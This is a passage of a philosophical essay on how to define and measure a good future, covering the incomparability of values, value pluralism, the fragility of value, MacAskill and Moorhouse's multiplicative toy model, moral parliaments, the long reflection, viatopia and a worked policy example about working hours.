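Many people prefer the second coin toss because nobody ends up worse off than anybody else. They have to reject one of the assumptions, as several philosophers have. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to society. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and it would be equally good to give it to either. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to one of them outright, but tossing a coin seems fairer. A defender can reply that unfair treatment harms the person who suffers it, so a full description of the outcomes would include that harm. This reply can protect the axiom from almost any counterexample, but the axiom then rules out less.

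Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities may not be amounts of welfare. Suppose both people are cautious, and value 25 units of welfare for certain the same as a coin toss between 0 and 100. We could represent this by a utility equal to the square root of welfare, since the square root of 25 is 5, halfway between the square roots of 0 and 100. With equal weights, the theorem then ranks a society in which both people have 25 equally with one in which the first person has 100 and the second has 0, even though total welfare is 50 in the first society and 100 in the second. So the theorem supports adding up these utilities, but showing that they measure welfare requires a further argument.

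The theorem doesn't show that people's weights are equal. It covers only a fixed group of people, so it doesn't settle how to compare populations of different sizes. It also starts from a utility for each person, so anyone using it has to decide beforehand how much friendship is worth compared with knowledge. If some pairs of goods can't be ranked at all, the theorem's first assumption is false.

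### The small-improvement argument

In one possible future, people come to understand the universe far better than we do. In another, they learn much less, but their friendships are far deeper. You might think that neither future is better. An argument that Joseph Raz and other philosophers developed suggests that this doesn't make them equally good.

Suppose scientists in the first future solve one more minor problem, making that future better than it was. If the two original futures were equally good, the improved one would be better than the future of deep friendships. But most people who couldn't choose before still can't. So neither of the original futures is better, and they aren't equally good either. Philosophers often call such options *incomparable*.

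The monist can answer that people don't know which future is better. If you hold a sack of flour in one hand and a sack of potatoes in the other, you may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a potato. But either one sack is heavier or they weigh the same. Similarly, the small improvement may show only that our judgements are imprecise.

The philosopher Ruth Chang replies in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with cases where ignorance is a less likely explanation. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, you may find that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea might taste better than the first tea but still no better than the coffee. You don't seem to be missing any fact about your own taste. The monist could insist that you are a poor judge even of your own taste, but a scale can measure the weight of sacks of flour, and nobody has found a similar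 quantity to measure in the two futures.

Chang thinks comparison is still possible. In her example, Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. We can then imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small difference can't make one painter comparable with Mozart and the next not. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even if neither is more creative and they aren't exactly equal. She calls them *on a par*, a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Parfit's idea that some populations are imprecisely equal is very similar.

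Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, so even a single grain must be a heap. Many steps that each seem harmless can lead to a false conclusion. The philosopher John Broome uses the comparison with heaps to explain the cases differently. He thinks "better than" is vague, so there may be no definite answer about which future is better, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. On this view, we could make "better" more precise in several ways, each of which would give a complete ranking.

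Even if we accept that people can't rank the two futures, it is hard to say whether the reason is ignorance, vagueness or parity. If it is ignorance, a correct number exists but may be impossible to find. If it is vagueness, there are many acceptable formulas. If it is parity, no single number can represent the whole ranking, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. An index might then give each world a range, and rank one world above another only when their ranges don't overlap.

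### Berlin's pluralism

Isaiah Berlin thought the search for a single standard was dangerous as well as mistaken. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argues that people have many ultimate goals, and that these goals conflict and can't be fully reconciled, even in principle. A society that gives people more liberty may have to accept less equality. Whichever it chooses, the gain doesn't cancel the loss of the other. Berlin blamed the belief in one final solution for much of the killing in the name of justice, progress and the happiness of future generations, because people who are certain they have found the answer can justify almost any sacrifice for it.

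This is a good argument against certainty, and the history of eugenics supports it. It has less bearing on whether liberty and equality can be compared. Patients choosing between a treatment with a better chance of survival and one with less pain lose something either way, but one choice can still be better. Someone can believe in a single correct ranking while admitting to knowing very little about it, or believe that it ranks liberty highly. Berlin himself thought some compromises between conflicting values were better than others.

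Pluralism is also compatible with a single score. If the value of a world were the product of its knowledge and its friendship, there would be two basic goods and one number. So a monist can't prove that there is only one basic good just by showing that goodness can have a single score.

### Exploiting gaps in a ranking

Monists also argue for completeness on the grounds that anyone with incomplete preferences can be led into a plain loss. Call the future of knowledge K, its slightly improved version K+, and the future of deep friendships F. Suppose a civilisation is heading for K+ and has no preference between F and either version of K.

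1. Somebody offers to exchange K+ for F. The civilisation has no preference, so it may accept.
2. Somebody then offers to exchange F for K. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.
3. It now has K, which it considers worse than the K+ it started with.

If the two exchanges each had a small fee, it would be paying to make itself worse off. Someone with complete and transitive preferences would never do this.

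Incomplete preferences permit the loss but don't force it, because the civilisation can decline either offer. It can also prevent the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up K+, it would then refuse to exchange F for K. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends this kind of argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects that options that are no longer available shouldn't affect what it is rational to choose now. But people often take such options into account. Someone who turned down a job in Paris to stay near their parents has a reason not to move away from them for a worse job in Paris.

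Even if the rule failed, the argument would show only that complete preferences are useful. A civilisation could protect itself by inventing a ranking of K and F and sticking to it, the way drivers agree to keep to the left, but that wouldn't make the ranking true.

### One function and one simple property

The dispute about completeness is about whether overall goodness can be written as one function. Most proposals for measuring humanity's success make the much bolder claim that one simple, measurable property *is* that function. The theorems don't support this claim. Debreu's theorem requires the whole ranking first, and the function only summarises it. That function might depend on hundreds of things in ways nobody could write down.

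Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that no simple property will do. He imagines minds that keep almost everything people value but lack one part of it:

- A mind that doesn't value novelty might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that values pleasant feelings, but not what they are about, might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either.
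- A mind that values discovery, but not experience, might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky thinks each of these futures would be almost worthless, and that a future will be good only if something with detailed human values steers it. His view combines two claims, that human value is complex and that it is fragile. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines complexity as the claim that a few simple rules can't sum up what people value, and fragility as the claim that losing even a small part of what they value could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. It compares fragility to getting nine of the ten digits in a phone number right, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

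Values could be complex without being fragile. If a hundred goods added up, a future that lacked one of them might lose only 1% of its value. Values are fragile only if some goods are essential to the value of the rest, and the example of discoveries that nobody enjoys is good evidence that experience is one of these. The example of novelty is less clear. Someone who replays a wonderful experience without getting bored may be missing a great deal, but it isn't obvious that their life is worth almost nothing.

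Another objection is that people may notice an omission before it does much harm. The AI researcher Katja Grace made this point about artificial intelligence, where much depends on whether people can correct a system faster than its influence grows. *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, a response to Grace's essay, argues that it makes little sense to ask whether value is fragile without specifying the kind of error and what happens after it. This is a fair criticism of fragility as a prediction, but a definition of success that omits something important is wrong even if people notice in time.

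A hedonist will reject Yudkowsky's examples more directly. People's concerns are complicated, but they may all matter only because of how they affect experience. The criterion could then be short even though human psychology is complicated, just as a few laws of motion explain the complicated paths of the planets. The hedonist still has to accept endless repeated bliss as an ideal future, but the complexity of people's concerns doesn't by itself refute hedonism.

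## Deciding without an agreed final criterion

Governments and charities have to make decisions without waiting for philosophers to agree on what is ultimately good. How much the lack of agreement matters depends on what they could lose by using the wrong criterion.

### Agreement now, divergence later

If a clinic cures a child's malaria, she feels better, gets something she wants, and can go back to her friends and lessons. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists all count this as a benefit, so the clinic's managers don't need to know which of them is right.

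Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that this agreement might not last in a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. Philosophers test theories of welfare against familiar cases, and few would accept a theory that gave the wrong answer about malaria. The remaining theories therefore give similar answers in familiar cases but can differ widely in unfamiliar ones, just as curves drawn through the same points can be far apart beyond them.

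Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" to show what an advanced civilisation could lose. A hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives without war, and the Earth's environment has recovered. Hardly anyone there would complain, but on some views it would still waste most of what was possible. If total welfare is what counts, it is far too small. If its citizens own conscious digital minds, those minds might live much worse than they could have. Giving them full voting rights could be just as big a mistake if human values have special importance, because digital minds might multiply quickly and outvote everyone else. For many such questions, no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

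### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one mistake could spoil an otherwise good future. In this model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

With five factors, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. One low factor is enough to make a future's value low. For example, a future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a value of only 0.03, even though its scores average 0.73.

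Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how much depends on them. In the middle column below, the five factors are always equal. In the last column, they are independent again, but the value is their average.

| | Multiplied, independent | Multiplied, always equal | Averaged, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.995 | 0.87 |
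| Futures worth at least half the 99.9th percentile | 2% | 13% | 69% |

Most of the pessimism comes from multiplying the values of different goods. Multiplying makes sense for goods that are worth little without each other, such as discoveries and someone to enjoy them, but it makes less sense for knowledge and friendship, since a person with few friends can still benefit from understanding the world.

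The mean value also depends on whether the factors are independent. It is more than five times as high when they move together, even though each factor still averages 0.5. Moorhouse makes the same general point in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. Some correlation seems likely, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other hard questions well too.

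The model may also be too optimistic. None of its factors can be negative, so it can't represent a future that is worse than nothing. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left out very bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely.

### What a value of 0.03 means

Outside the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill give near-term extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible" future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.03 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 3% chance of the best feasible future and a 97% chance of extinction.

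So a low number doesn't mean a bad future. Moorhouse stresses that a world worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than ours, and that all its joy and discovery would be real. In the model, the loss from a wrong criterion is the good that people miss out on, which may be enormous even if nobody ever notices it.

The definition also relies on people's judgements about gambles. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* reports its writers' strong intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who trusts that intuition must value common-sense utopia at more than 0.1, and anyone who would refuse even a 50% chance of the best future must value it at more than 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition is mistaken. They also consider only views that rank every pair of gambles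 and satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. If some futures are incomparable, those futures have no such values.

### Why most views make the target narrow

They call a view "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best one, and "fussy" if few do. Most of the views they examine turn out to be fussy, for several different reasons:

- *Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit.* There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. It would also need to use its resources in almost exactly the best way.
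- *There is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe.* The universe probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. A short stretch of a curve is almost straight, so in practice this view works like the one without a limit.
- *There is a ceiling on the good humanity adds, and another on the bad.* If a utopia around one star gets halfway to the first ceiling, one star's worth of misery gets halfway to the second. A civilisation spread across all the stars within reach would then fall short if only one part in 10²² of its resources went to something bad.
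- *We subtract the bad from the good first, and the ceiling applies to the result.* This view is easygoing, but it is very sensitive when good and bad nearly balance. If millions of galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled out millions of galaxies of suffering, adding one small utopia would turn a world no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

A reader called OscarD suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that gradually levels off, which avoids the sudden change. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed something similar and that it has other problems. For example, it would probably count near-term extinction as an improvement in expectation, because the worst futures could be much worse than the best ones are good.

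The argument shows that easygoing formulas are hard to construct, which is some evidence against them. But easygoing views aren't implausible just because most of the alternatives are fussy, and they fit many people's intuitions better. Society also isn't necessarily unlikely to hit a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how often society would hit it if people tried no harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about.

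Another objection, from the AI researcher Carl Shulman, is that if the future depends on many factors, people who fix one will still get most of the others wrong. In the toy model, raising one factor from its average of 0.5 to a certain 1 doubles the expected value, which adds 0.03 if there are five factors but less than 10⁻³⁰ if there are a hundred. Shulman concludes that it matters more to protect futures in which people would get things right anyway. MacAskill accepts this for a hundred factors but not for five, and nobody knows how many there are.

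### Minimum thresholds for everyone

One way to decide without a final criterion is to require that everybody has enough of certain basic things, such as food, health and personal freedom. Nussbaum's capabilities are one list of such things. This rule excludes any option that leaves somebody below the minimum when another option would not. It suits cases where theories of welfare differ about the best life but hunger and untreated illness are bad under most of them.

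The rule helps less when some people will fall below the line whatever happens. Suppose the minimum health score is 0.50, and a government can either raise 100 people from 0.48 to 0.50 or raise 50 people from 0.10 to 0.40. Counting people at or above the line favours the first programme, although it adds only 2 points in total and the second adds 15. The government could give more weight to people further below the line, but it must then decide how much more. Risk causes a similar problem, because almost any policy for a large population has some chance of pushing somebody below the minimum.

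### Removing agreed evils first

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that reformers should fight the greatest and most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. He called this piecemeal engineering. People who disagree about the ideal society can agree that there are too few hospitals, and mistakes in a small reform are easier to notice and undo.

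Reducing evil would make a terrible final criterion. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who wanted only to minimise suffering should painlessly kill everyone. Using the reduction of evil to decide which reforms to try first avoids this problem, since almost everybody would count the killing as an evil.

People also disagree about what the greatest evils are. Moorhouse and MacAskill list what different moral views count as catastrophes today. Opponents of abortion count the more than 70 million abortions a year, people who give equal weight to everyone regardless of nationality count the millions of child deaths from easily preventable diseases, and many socialists count capitalism itself. Nearly everyone thinks the children's deaths are bad, but they may still disagree about what to tackle first.

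In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill objects that fixing problems one by one gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. He has in mind the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. People may then have to choose between speeding up to cure diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser and safer first. Reformers who always take the next small improvement may also miss a much better outcome, because reaching it could require changes that make things worse at first.

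Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an island that an expedition hopes to reach, though they are pessimistic about getting there. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* replies that if we will probably miss the island, it may be better to improve the ship, which represents society, and head for better waters nearby. This is a good defense of gradual improvement as long as the improvements don't make the island harder to reach.

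### Weighing rival theories

We could also divide our credence among several theories and choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by credence. This takes each theory into account, but the theories don't share a common unit of value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three theories, each with a credence of one third. Under all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 under two of them, but only 0.0001 under the third, because that theory has no ceiling on value. Its average value is 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

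This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories. If instead the gap between extinction and common-sense utopia is the same on all three, and we call that gap 1, the best future is worth 1.25 on two theories and 10,000 on the third, an average of about 3,334. A 0.03% chance of the best future is then as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Only the scale has changed, since the credences and each theory's own ranking of gambles are the same as before.

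They reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, anyone using this scale would have had to cut the weight of the theory without a ceiling to less than a billionth of its previous level in the choices they already faced. One alternative is to equalise how widely values vary on each theory. Another is to compare theories two at a time and look for something they agree about, such as how bad suffering is.

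These methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bolder option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. The first scale strongly favours the safe option. Equalising the variation makes the two options nearly equal, and comparing the theories in pairs favours the bolder one.

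A *moral parliament*, which Bostrom proposed in 2009 and developed with Toby Ord, does not use a common scale. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. If hedonism has 60% of the seats and an objective list theory has 40%, a simple majority vote would let the hedonist delegates decide everything. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. The objective list delegates could then give way on taxes in return for keeping the universities open.

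Negotiation among imaginary delegates for different moral theories is closer to how people with different values already live together, and it makes it harder for one theory to determine every decision because the stakes are enormous by its standards. But somebody has to choose the credence given to each theory, the agenda, and what happens if the delegates can't agree. It is also hard to predict what the delegates would accept, so someone with a favourite policy can easily imagine them voting for it.

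### A long period of reflection

MacAskill and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best society would be before doing anything irreversible. Earlier generations confidently accepted slavery and the subjection of women, so we are probably making serious mistakes too. If humanity could last for millions of years, it makes sense to spend a few centuries finding those mistakes. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a version of the *Viatopia* essay with readers' comments, MacAskill adds that superintelligent help could greatly shorten the process.

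However, waiting is not neutral, because people who are ill or oppressed need help before the reflection ends, and some of that help will depend on disputed values. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible changes everywhere would take a very powerful world government. Such a government might also prolong the reflection to protect its own power.

Reflection may not lead to agreement either, and more time alone doesn't solve the problems Wei Dai raises in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and thinks most people lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values. He adds that people partly use moral views to gain status, but rarely admit it because doing so would lower their status.

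### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of *viatopia*, a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody in it knows yet what that future would be like. The long reflection is one possible version. MacAskill thinks a society can benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a low risk of catastrophe before it knows what future it wants, just as a teenager can benefit from a good education before she knows what career she wants. He bases this on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want.

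Viatopia also requires ways to choose well. MacAskill wants society to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, organise debate so that better arguments win, and make these arrangements hard to overturn. Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that MacAskill's earlier book made a similar case by comparing society's values to molten glass, which should stay soft so that later generations can reshape it.

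One reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The example of the teenager partly answers this, since it is easier to see that a nuclear war would ruin most plans than to say which plan is best. Mathers also noticed that the list doesn't mention concentration of power. This is a serious gap, because wealth and technology would help a dictator as much as anyone else. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, does treat the distribution of power as a key question and reports MacAskill's comparison with the US Constitutional Convention. He thinks the convention locked in a process that allowed experiments, rather than locking in a particular outcome. But it also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, so people designing a process can still lock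 in a great evil.

By MacAskill's exact definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.95 and a 40% chance of extinction qualifies, with an expected value of 0.57, while a society certain to reach a happy, peaceful future worth 0.4 does not. He lists very low catastrophic risk as something a viatopia should have, but the definition by itself doesn't require it.

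### How a criterion comes back in

Each of these procedures requires judgements about what is good. Someone has to decide where the minimum lies, which evils are urgent, which theories deserve credence, and which arguments are better. Keeping options open requires such judgements too, because nobody wants to preserve the option of bringing back slavery, and the option to stop a war matters more than the option to build more museums. Viatopia depends most directly on a criterion, because its definition refers to the best feasible future.

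Describing an ideal process doesn't avoid the problem. *Skepticism about Unconstrained Utopianism* argues that different models of morally perfect decision-making lead to different principles, so we have to decide which model fits the kind of practice we want guidance about before we can choose between the principles. One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested using markets to find the best future, with competition rules and taxes on harmful side effects. Ord replied that an efficient market can leave one person in luxury and eight billion in misery. The reader agreed that redistribution was needed, which means someone has to judge how much to redistribute.

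However, the procedures can work with much less than a complete criterion. We can know that torture is bad without knowing how much friendship is worth compared with knowledge, just as doctors could recognise many illnesses long before anyone had a good theory of health. Eckersley's rankings have the same advantage because they leave some comparisons open. But a procedure that uses fewer judgements will leave more choices undecided.

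### A policy that raises output and lowers happiness

Suppose a country with ten million adults considers abolishing its limit on weekly working hours. Output would rise by £15 billion a year, or £1,500 per adult. Average life satisfaction would fall from 7.0 to 6.9, because one million people would have to work extra night shifts and would each report one point less, while nobody else's answer would change.

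Under a minimum threshold, the test is what happens to the million people working the extra shifts. If the shifts make them ill, or they can't refuse without losing their homes, the policy fails as it stands. If they go from 8 to 7 but stay healthy and free to leave, the threshold is no reason to reject the policy.

Under Popper's approach, exhaustion counts as an evil, but so do the long hospital queues that higher tax revenue could shorten. The natural first step is to try the policy in one region and reverse it if it goes badly.

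Weighing the two effects requires an exchange rate. At the British Treasury's central value of £13,000 for one point of satisfaction for one year, the loss is £13 billion, which is less than the £15 billion gain, so the policy passes. At the upper value of £16,000, the loss is £16 billion and the policy fails. The satisfaction scores may already include people's enjoyment of the extra money, in which case counting the full £15 billion as a gain counts that benefit twice. Delegates in a moral parliament could avoid some of this dispute by agreeing to the policy in return for a right to refuse night work and better pay for those who accept it.

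The idea of a long reflection helps little here, because a legislature can repeal the law without first settling what welfare is. Someone aiming for viatopia would welcome the extra wealth but worry that exhausted citizens would have less time to think, and that companies that profit from the change might become powerful enough to block repeal.

All the procedures can support a cautious version of the policy, with a right to refuse, compensation for night workers, and a regional trial that ends unless the legislature renews it. Officials would report the night workers' health and satisfaction separately, so that these results wouldn't be lost in the national average. Although the procedures share many assumptions, their agreement is useful because people with quite different theories of welfare can accept those assumptions.

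The agreement ends if the trial succeeds in every other way but willing, healthy night workers are still slightly less satisfied. Legislators will then have to decide how much output is worth that loss and defend their choice.
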